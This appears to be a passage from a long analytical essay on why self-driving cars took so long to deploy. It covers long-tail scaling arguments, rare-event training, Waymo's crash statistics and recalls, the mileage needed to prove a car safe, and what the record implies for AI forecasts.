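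If work is measured in miles, each nine takes the same work only in the case in the table's last row, where there is a fixed number of equally common kinds of situation. Roads are not like that. But Karpathy may have been thinking of engineers' work. Suppose each kind of situation is 10 per cent rarer than the one before, and engineers fix them one at a time. Then every 22 fixes add a nine. Finding the next 22 kinds takes ten times as many miles, but a growing fleet can supply them. If frequencies instead fall as k<sup>−2</sup>, the number of fixes needed grows tenfold with each nine. Engineers would need about 60 fixes to get the remaining share down to 1 per cent, 600 for 0.1 per cent and 6,000 for 0.01 per cent, unless one fix covers many kinds at once.

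The claim can also hold when progress is measured in time. As long as the fleet's mileage grows exponentially, every row with a power law also gives a constant number of months per nine. But that growth cannot last. At its recent growth rate, Waymo's total would exceed a full year of all American driving in under six years, which is enough time for only two more nines if s = 2. Developers could continue in simulators, but a car can practise there only on the rare cases the simulator includes.

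### Why rare dangers teach so little

The discussion so far has assumed that one encounter is enough to learn a new kind of situation. Neural networks learn more slowly, because training averages small parameter changes from many examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous examples have little influence on training because ordinary ones far outnumber them.

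In a hypothetical case, one example in 10,000 is a near miss that pushes a parameter up by 1, and each ordinary example pushes it up or down by 1 at random. In a million examples, the near misses add up to +100, but the ordinary examples typically add up to about 1,000 in one direction or the other. The useful push from the near misses only equals this noise after 100 million examples.

Liu and Feng prove more generally that if a share ρ of the examples carries all the information about safety, ignoring the others cuts the variance of the estimated shift by a factor of at least 1/ρ. With one relevant example in a million, a developer who uses all the examples needs at least a million times as many for the same precision. The proof assumes that ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that each is as noisy as a dangerous one. The second assumption is most plausible at the start of training,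 when the parameters are random. Once a network handles ordinary traffic well, ordinary examples produce only small shifts, so the real factor is probably lower.

The obvious remedy is to train only on the examples that matter, but these are hard to identify. The network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn how crashes are avoided. Most of the recording of a crash is also uninformative, because nothing is wrong until, say, another driver swerves. Automatic detection is difficult because danger is so rare. If danger follows one moment in a million, a detector that wrongly flags one safe moment in a thousand raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real danger. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, propose training such a detector in stages, with dangerous moments more common at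 each stage.

Feng, Liu and colleagues applied the remedy to testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make hostile manoeuvres, using only the moments in which a crash was possible. Crashes then happened far more often than in real traffic, so the researchers gave each one less weight. If the simulator makes a dangerous lane change 1,000 times too common, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This made it 1,000 to 100,000 times faster to estimate a car's crash rate, though the developer still has to make the car safer.

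A simulator can show how far a program falls short of human drivers. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated drives with Autoware, an open-source driving program. Autoware's simulated car crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as human drivers do. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of everything around the car, so poor vision can't explain the crashes.

### Scaling laws from a long tail

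Some researchers think the long tail causes the scaling laws measured for driving and language, because learning from a long tail produces the same kind of curve. Hutter pointed out that a model with a fixed number of things to learn should improve faster than real networks do. He tested his own model on the text of one book, in which more than half of the distinct words appear only once, and its error fell roughly as a power of the amount of text. He calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of neural networks, which do more than look up past cases, but believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

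In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to neural networks. They suppose that a network's ability consists of separate skills, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the remaining loss. To look for skills in a language model, they grouped words whose errors call for similar changes to the model's parameters. The frequencies of the groups roughly followed the predicted power law, though they present this finding as tentative.

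The theory also predicts how the loss falls with more data. A network with room for K skills has a loss proportional to K<sup>−(s−1)</sup>, but meeting K skills takes K<sup>s</sup> examples. If the loss falls with size as N<sup>−a</sup>, it should therefore fall with data as D<sup>−a/(1+a)</sup>. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for language models give a = 0.348, so the exponent for data should be 0.26, but they found 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes a similar pattern, in which the theory predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training.

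One possible reason is that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, rather than one after another. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests this and derives the power law from more basic assumptions. Power laws may also have sources other than the tail. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) examines invented languages whose grammar rules nest inside each other. The frequencies of the rules determine how fast a network's error falls when it classifies sentences. When it predicts the next word, the nesting determines the overall slope of the error curve, and the frequencies affect only the details.

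In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that networks may need to memorise rare examples, though engineers usually regard memorisation as a fault. By memorising, he means that a network gets an example right if it trained on that example but would probably get it wrong otherwise. If the training data contains only one example of a rare kind, that example is all the network has to go on when the kind turns up again.

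For s = 2, the formula gives about 69 situations among 10,000 that are the only ones of their kind. A learner that remembers them fails in 0.69 per cent of new situations, while one that dismisses them as flukes fails in 1.04 per cent, half as many again. But some one-off examples really are flukes. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that during training a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a useful rare one, so a network that memorises the useful examples will also memorise the mislabelled ones.

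Experiments on images and text, including those in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), support Feldman's argument. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), a model can sometimes handle new cases by combining rare features it has memorised separately. For example, a driving system that has memorised one fallen tree and one broken traffic light might then cope with both at the same junction.

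If these theories are even roughly right, the hardware account and the difficulty account partly describe the same thing. The tail is a property of roads and languages, and it was as long in 1995 as it is now. But handling it takes examples, parameters and operations, so progress depends on how fast those get cheaper. With s = 2, a tenfold cut in failures requires a network with room for ten times as many kinds, and a hundred times as much experience. Ideas still matter, because a network that recognises two situations as versions of the same one has fewer kinds to learn. A better method might also raise s, which more of the same practice cannot do. An increase from 1.5 to 2 would reduce the experience needed for a tenfold cut in failures from 1,000 times as much to 100 times as much.

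### How often the cars crash

For driving, the nines can be counted from the share of miles driven without an injury crash. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 99.9996 per cent of their miles are free of one, which is five nines. Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 for its own cars, or six nines. The table gives approximate totals for Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact.

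| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The human figures come from police reports, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, on the assumption that 32 per cent are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

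The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The current figures, which cover almost five times as many miles, are 96 and 93 per cent.

Outside researchers also find that Waymo's cars crash less, though by a smaller margin. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. ConsumerAffairs'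 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives the count as 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between 60 and 76 per cent. The rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven very few miles.

Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with recent cars that had driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it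 needs no mileage figures. Its results also suggest fewer crashes at intersections and fewer involving a single vehicle.

Waymo could get these results even if its cars handle rare situations worse than people do. Many human crashes happen in ordinary situations because the driver is tired, drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. A car that is always alert avoids most of those crashes, so it can crash much less often than people overall.

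### Odd failures of 2025 and 2026

School buses have caused Waymo the most persistent trouble. American drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than people in this situation, but the Austin school district reported five more violations that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation because most of the violations had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school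 bus safety violations* reports.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a violation that shows how hard it can be to say what went wrong. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a query to a remote helper in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

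A power cut on 20 December 2025 left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request for a person to confirm its decision. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), there were so many requests at once that cars blocked streets while waiting for answers. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the software and the helpers treat each car separately.

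The tail formula doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that situations arrive one at a time. A power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same rare situation at once, and a team of helpers large enough for a normal day can't keep up. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

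Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because, on roads with higher speed limits, they could detect standing water, slow down and then drive into it. An empty car did this in Texas on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo had no permanent repair at the time. Its temporary repair was new maps and tighter limits on driving in bad weather, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

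The two recalls of November 2026 concern closed freeway lanes and police officers who direct traffic by hand. Cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without a collision. The recall concerning police officers followed a crash on 8 May. A car had stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove into another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

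| Situation | Rare for one car? | New to the software? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | No | No | A child's life |
| Dark traffic light | Yes | No | Small for one car, large for a fleet |
| Flooded fast road | Yes | Not entirely, since the car detected the water | Loss of control |
| Closed freeway lane | Fairly | Probably not | Road workers' lives |
| Officer hidden by traffic | Yes | Possibly | A collision |

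Anyone could have imagined these situations, and in most of them the car detected something unusual but then failed to respond properly. A faster computer would not obviously have helped with any of them. One repair did not fix all the school bus failures, which suggests that what people regard as one kind of situation can be many kinds for the software. For floods and freeways, Waymo chose the third remedy Liu and Feng list, making the dangerous situation rarer. Liu and Feng had roadside sensors in mind, but keeping the cars away also works, though it makes the service smaller.

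### Do people reason their way through?

Liu and Feng also propose working out what to do in rare events from knowledge of ordinary ones. People have to do this because even a lifetime of driving gives them few emergencies to learn from. Over 650,000 miles at the average crash rate, a driver will be in two or three crashes that injure anybody. But a driver who has never seen a flooded road, for example, still knows that water can be deep and that engines stop in it.

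But people often have this knowledge and fail to use it. According to the US Centers for Disease Control, more than half of flood drownings result from people driving into the water, and five drivers in Austin passed a bus even though they must all have learned what its signals meant. It would be fairer to say that people handle new situations unreliably but without special training, while Waymo's cars very reliably handle the situations their developers have prepared them for.

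Developers are now trying to give cars the general knowledge of language models. In December 2025 Waymo described a software component it had trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. Its example was a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The lane has enough room for the car, but the model identifies the fire as a reason to keep away. Waymo has not published how many failures this prevents.

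Published experiments show some progress. NVIDIA researchers trained a driving model called *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) to write down its reasons before choosing a path. On difficult cases, its paths were up to 12 per cent more accurate than those of a model that only predicted paths, and in simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often. Another model, Poutine, won Waymo's 2025 competition on rare driving situations. It started as a general model of images and text with 3 billion parameters, and learned to drive from 83 hours of ordinary recordings and 11 hours of rare cases, which is close to the amount of practice a human learner gets. However, entrants only had to predict a path for the next few seconds, which was compared with paths that people had rated, so the competition did not test how Poutine would handle the results of its own decisions.

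Written reasoning also makes the on-board computer matter again, because a network has to read its parameters from memory for every token it writes. With Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, a network with 3 billion 8-bit parameters could write about seven tokens in a tenth of a second. A stopped car has time for longer reasoning. In moving traffic, it would need a faster computer or a network that has learned to reach the same decision without writing out the steps.

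## What slow deployment does and does not tell forecasters

People still do almost all the driving in the United States, but only delays that better software or faster computers would have shortened are evidence about AI. A forecaster therefore has to separate the delay before driverless service began from its slow spread afterward. Until 2020 nobody sold driverless rides to the public, because hardly anyone had a car good enough to offer them. Waymo has had one since then, but its spread from one suburb to fifteen cities has also depended on permits, money and public trust.

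### Why a half-good translator is useful and a half-good driver is not

An unreliable translation program can still save work, because readers can usually correct a bad translation before it does any harm. If a translator produces 300 words an hour from scratch but can correct 900 words an hour of machine output, the program triples her output even if it makes a mistake in every paragraph. Someone supervising a car has to watch the road for the whole trip, because a wrong turn into oncoming traffic can't be undone and there may be only a second to react. An hour of supervised driving therefore takes an hour of labour. Translation programs could earn money long before they were reliable, but a robotaxi saves no wages until it can drive without a supervisor in the car.

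### How many miles prove a car safe?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it takes to prove that a car is safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate r, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be e<sup>−rn</sup>. A fleet with no deaths can rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence once this chance falls to 5 per cent:

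e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

n = 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Proving that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people would take about 11 billion miles. With human drivers, there would be about 120 deaths over that distance, so cars that were 20 per cent safer would have about 24 fewer. That difference is only about twice the variation that chance alone produces (√120, or about 11).

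The need to prove safety doesn't explain the wait before 2020, because Waymo opened its service more than two years before it reached its first million driverless miles. Its total was 271.3 million miles at the end of June 2026 and probably passed RAND's figure of 275 million within about a week. But that figure applies only if there are no deaths, whoever is at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. With one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and with two to 578 million.

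Counting injuries instead of deaths requires far fewer miles, because injuries are much more common. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the same formula gives only 0.8 million miles. Waymo's cars do have injury crashes, but their rate is so far below the human rate that chance can't explain the difference. Simulators that concentrate on dangerous moments also greatly reduce the driving needed.

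A regulator can use the injury record as evidence about deaths too. Suppose that, based on this record, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the cars' death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 20 per cent chance that the two rates are equal. After about 160 million miles without a death, she would be 95 per cent confident in the lower rate, because such a record is 4.75 times as likely at that rate as at the human rate.

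### Permits, prices and remote helpers

Regulation does not explain much of the wait before 2020 either. In 2015 Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars, and in 2018 he explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside. Waymo's public service there began more than two years later. Regulation has had more effect since 2020, especially in California, where Tesla still needs a safety driver in every robotaxi and Waymo has lost access to the freeways.

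One accident can also set a company back severely. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

The price of a car matters most once the software works. Waymo provided over 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026 with roughly 4,000 cars, or about 18 rides per car per day. At that rate, a $150,000 car that lasted five years would add about $4.60 to each ride, and a $60,000 car would add about $1.80.

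Remote helpers are a smaller expense. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Using so few people saves most of the cost of drivers, but they still help with some of the hardest situations, so the number of cities served slightly overstates what the AI can do alone.

Waymo has not been short of money. It raised $16 billion that same month, and Google had paid for the project since 2009. Investment probably affects the fleet's growth rate more than it affected the date of the first driverless ride.

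### Does the real world set a speed limit?

Slow deployment can slow AI progress if a program has to be in use before it can improve. In 2025 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan thinks AI will often have to learn unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Developers then have to wait for failures to happen, and customers may not want to suffer them.

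Cotra asked whether programs could instead learn from games, code and simulations, where experience is easy to get, and transfer those skills to messier work. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer, or truly convincing simulation, would count against his view. The evidence from driving is mixed: simulated practice on Singapore's map roughly doubled the success rate of a network trained in Boston, but Waymo still uses human drivers to prepare for each new city.

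Narayanan added that the harm errors can do explains much of why AI agents work well on some tasks and not others. An agent that writes research reports is more useful than one that shops online, because writing a report does not involve spending anyone's money.

Cotra then proposed a test relevant to the hardware explanation. Suppose a small team builds an agent that can reliably plan a wedding, but the agent checks everything three times, which makes it too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would convince him, since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no sign that more compute could make agents reliable without new ideas.

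Cotra worries that AI companies could develop very general systems through simulation and internal use, without needing the outside world, and that the public would have little warning of what those systems could do. Narayanan said he would change his views substantially if AI systems inside the companies were rapidly taking over team leadership and large spending decisions. In a July 2026 talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he acknowledged very rapid progress in software engineering and AI research, but still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

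Robotaxis support Narayanan's view for tasks where developers can only get the necessary experience on site and mistakes have serious consequences. They are weak evidence about tasks that a company can practise on its own computers.

### If general AI were near, would robotaxis be everywhere?

In 2023 the writer Yarrow Bouchard used self-driving cars to argue against early forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Her argument is roughly this:

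1. Driving is a narrow task and needs much less sophistication than AGI.
2. AI should therefore master driving well before it becomes general.
3. No company has a car that can drive wherever and whenever a typical person can.
4. So AGI by 2030 or 2035 is unlikely.

She also listed six ways this could be wrong and rated how plausible each was.

| Possible explanation | Bouchard's rating | What the record suggests |
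|---|---|---|
| Driving needs something close to AGI | Highly plausible | Waymo's cars manage without it, but only in chosen areas and with remote help |
| AI is improving so fast that AGI will follow soon after full self-driving | Moderately plausible | Nobody can check this yet |
| Developers lack enough driving data | Fairly implausible, given Tesla's fleet | Ordinary data is plentiful, but rare cases are scarce |
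| Robotics is too hard for AGI, or doesn't matter to it | Highly implausible | AI has improved faster at coding than at physical work |
| The car's computer is too small | The most plausible objection | Tesla's network leaves most of the memory unused |
| Cars can't learn by trial and error | Somewhat plausible | They can in simulators, and Tesla's customers correct mistakes on the road |

Bouchard asked why Tesla didn't fill the boot with graphics cards to give its cars more computing power. No company seems to have shown such an experiment in public.

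The second premise is the weakest part of the argument, because driving may be harder for a machine than work that requires a degree, an example of Moravec's paradox. The third premise also sets a strict standard. Cars that drive safely in most cities would change transport enormously even if they could not cross a mountain pass in a blizzard. One reader also replied that 2035 was still 12 years away, and that AlexNet had not existed 12 years before the reply.

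### A bet on ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available to the public in ten US cities by July 2023, and he later made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability of reaching ten cities at 60 per cent in April 2016, 50 to 60 per cent in mid-2017 and below 50 per cent by 2018. He lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline.

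Christiano concluded that he should have said 30 to 40 per cent, but that 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. All the bets depended on nearly the same event, so losing a dozen of them is little more informative than losing one. If his opponents gave ten cities a 20 per cent chance, they put the probability of failure at 80 per cent, while he put it at 40. Someone who began undecided between the two views should then favour his opponents' by two to one.

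His next forecast was more accurate. In 2023 his median estimate was that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities in another two and a half years, around January 2026. Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026, though some of them may not be among the 50 largest. His original bet, a seven-year forecast, was therefore about three years too early.

Christiano thinks that in AI generally, the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" is larger than it looks from outside, and that forecasters should give somewhat more weight to sceptical views. But he warns against expecting the need for reliability to delay the automation of every job as much as it delayed driving. Drivers have to make a long series of quick decisions and handle rare emergencies correctly, while software engineers can test their code before anyone uses it.

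He also rejects the claim that experts were wildly optimistic. Most people he spoke to thought 50 per cent was too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. By contrast, the researchers whose judgement he most respected thought his 2023 forecast for AI in general was too low. He gave a 30 per cent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

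### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers in the spring of 2016. Together, they gave a 50 per cent chance of AI matching people at translation by 2024 and at truck driving by 2027.

The translation forecast was good. In the survey, 42 researchers estimated when a program would translate about as well as a fluent speaker with no training in translation, for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. In the 2025 WMT comparison, the best programs beat professional translators from English into Czech and Chinese, though not into Egyptian Arabic. Since the survey's standard was only amateur quality, programs probably met it by 2024 or a little earlier.

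The truck forecast, which runs to the end of 2027, requires machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human drivers. Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back at the truck maker's request. One motorway route is a small part of trucking, so automating the whole job by the deadline looks unlikely.

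*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck driving than those surveyed in 2016. Forecasts also moved later for 15 of the 18 other tasks compared with 2016. Slow adoption does not explain these shifts, because the later surveys told respondents to consider only whether machines could do the job, not whether anyone would use them.

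The dates for translation and trucks are not quite comparable, because the survey treated translation as a task and truck driving as an occupation. Researchers give much later dates for occupations than for tasks. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round, taken in December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

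Katja Grace, who led the surveys, described another effect of wording in an interview with the podcaster Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. Asking for the year when something becomes 50 per cent likely gives dates about a decade earlier than asking how likely it is by a given year. The researchers averaged the results from the two versions. The three-year gap between the forecasts for translation and trucks is small compared with these effects.

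### How far should the record move a forecaster?

Driving looks slow compared with translation and coding only if we start counting in the 2010s. Translation took 62 years from its first public demonstration to Google's neural service, while driving took 25 years from the Navlab trip to Waymo's public service.

Suppose we do, and a forecaster begins by giving the hardware account and the difficulty account equal probability. Cars have to carry their computers, while translation and coding programs can run in data centres. She therefore gives the pattern a 40 per cent chance if the hardware account is right. If the difficulty account is right, slow driving is no surprise, but coding also involves unfamiliar problems and should have been slow as well, so she says 20 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation, then rescales the results so that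 they add up to one:

P(hardware | pattern) = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.67

The forecaster's probability for the hardware account rises from 50 to 67 per cent. But there may be a third explanation, that driving was slow because mistakes can kill and supervising the car saves no labour. She gives the pattern a 60 per cent chance if this explanation is right. The table is simplified by assuming that only one explanation is right.

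| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the pattern | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hardware | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Missing abilities | 33% | 20% | 17% |
| Costly mistakes | 33% | 60% | 50% |

The evidence still favours hardware over missing abilities by two to one, but her confidence in the hardware account has not changed. The 20 per cent is also debatable. Coding programs can practise against automatic tests, so a defender of the difficulty account could say that fast progress in coding was to be expected. If she raises the figure to 40 per cent, the pattern no longer favours either account.

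By the same rule, Bouchard's argument depends on how likely slow deployment of self-driving cars would be if AGI were near. A forecaster might give AGI by 2035 a 30 per cent chance, and think deployment this slow is 80 per cent likely if AGI is further off. If she thinks it is only 10 per cent likely with AGI by 2035, her AGI forecast falls to 5 per cent. If Bouchard's list of explanations persuades her to raise that 10 per cent to 60, her forecast falls only to 24 per cent.

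### Household robots

A household robot can use the home's internet connection to run a large network in a data centre, and it can usually pause to compute without causing an accident. If computing hardware is the main obstacle, we should first see robots that do chores competently but slowly, and they should get faster as computing gets cheaper. If abilities are missing, a robot that folds shirts well in a laboratory will fail in unfamiliar homes, however much time it has to compute. More experience would help, but it is harder to collect than driving data because people do housework with their own hands, whereas ordinary drivers can record useful examples with the same car that will later drive itself.

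If self-driving cars were delayed mainly because their mistakes can do serious harm, we should expect robots to start with chores where the worst likely outcome is a broken plate, and to look after children much later.

The 2016 survey suggests that forecasters can underestimate how hard physical work is for AI. Respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition only around 2050. By 2025, AI had reached gold-medal standard in another leading contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad, while robots still folded laundry slowly.

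### Long unsupervised office work

AI for office work can run in data centres, so it isn't limited by an on-board computer as a self-driving car is. On the hardware account, it should handle longer tasks as data centres grow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2028, and the public said 2037. When the survey began in April 2026, AI could reach the 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about an hour and a half.

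An agent with an 80 per cent success rate is still far from being able to work unsupervised. If it completes 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks and its failures are independent, it has only a 33 per cent chance of completing five in a row (0.8<sup>5</sup>). To complete 99 per cent of eight-hour tasks, it would have to fail about 22 times less often per hour. If its failure rate is constant, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time would have to grow from 8 hours to about 178, or four and a half doublings.

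How much this matters depends on the work. A manager can often check a report faster than she could write it, so even a mediocre agent can already save labour, as in translation. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or sends payments is more like a self-driving car, because its mistakes may do harm before anyone can check them.

If intrinsic difficulty explains the delays, AI should improve more slowly at long tasks outside software, because they often depend on unwritten knowledge within a firm and on learning on the job. Even capable AI may take years to spread. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. It gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under ten.

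Forecasters can compare the accounts before that happens. If the hardware account is right, reliable agents like Cotra's wedding planner should appear while they are still too expensive to sell, and then become cheaper. If the agents lack some of the necessary abilities, they will still make many of the same mistakes with ten times as much spent on each task.
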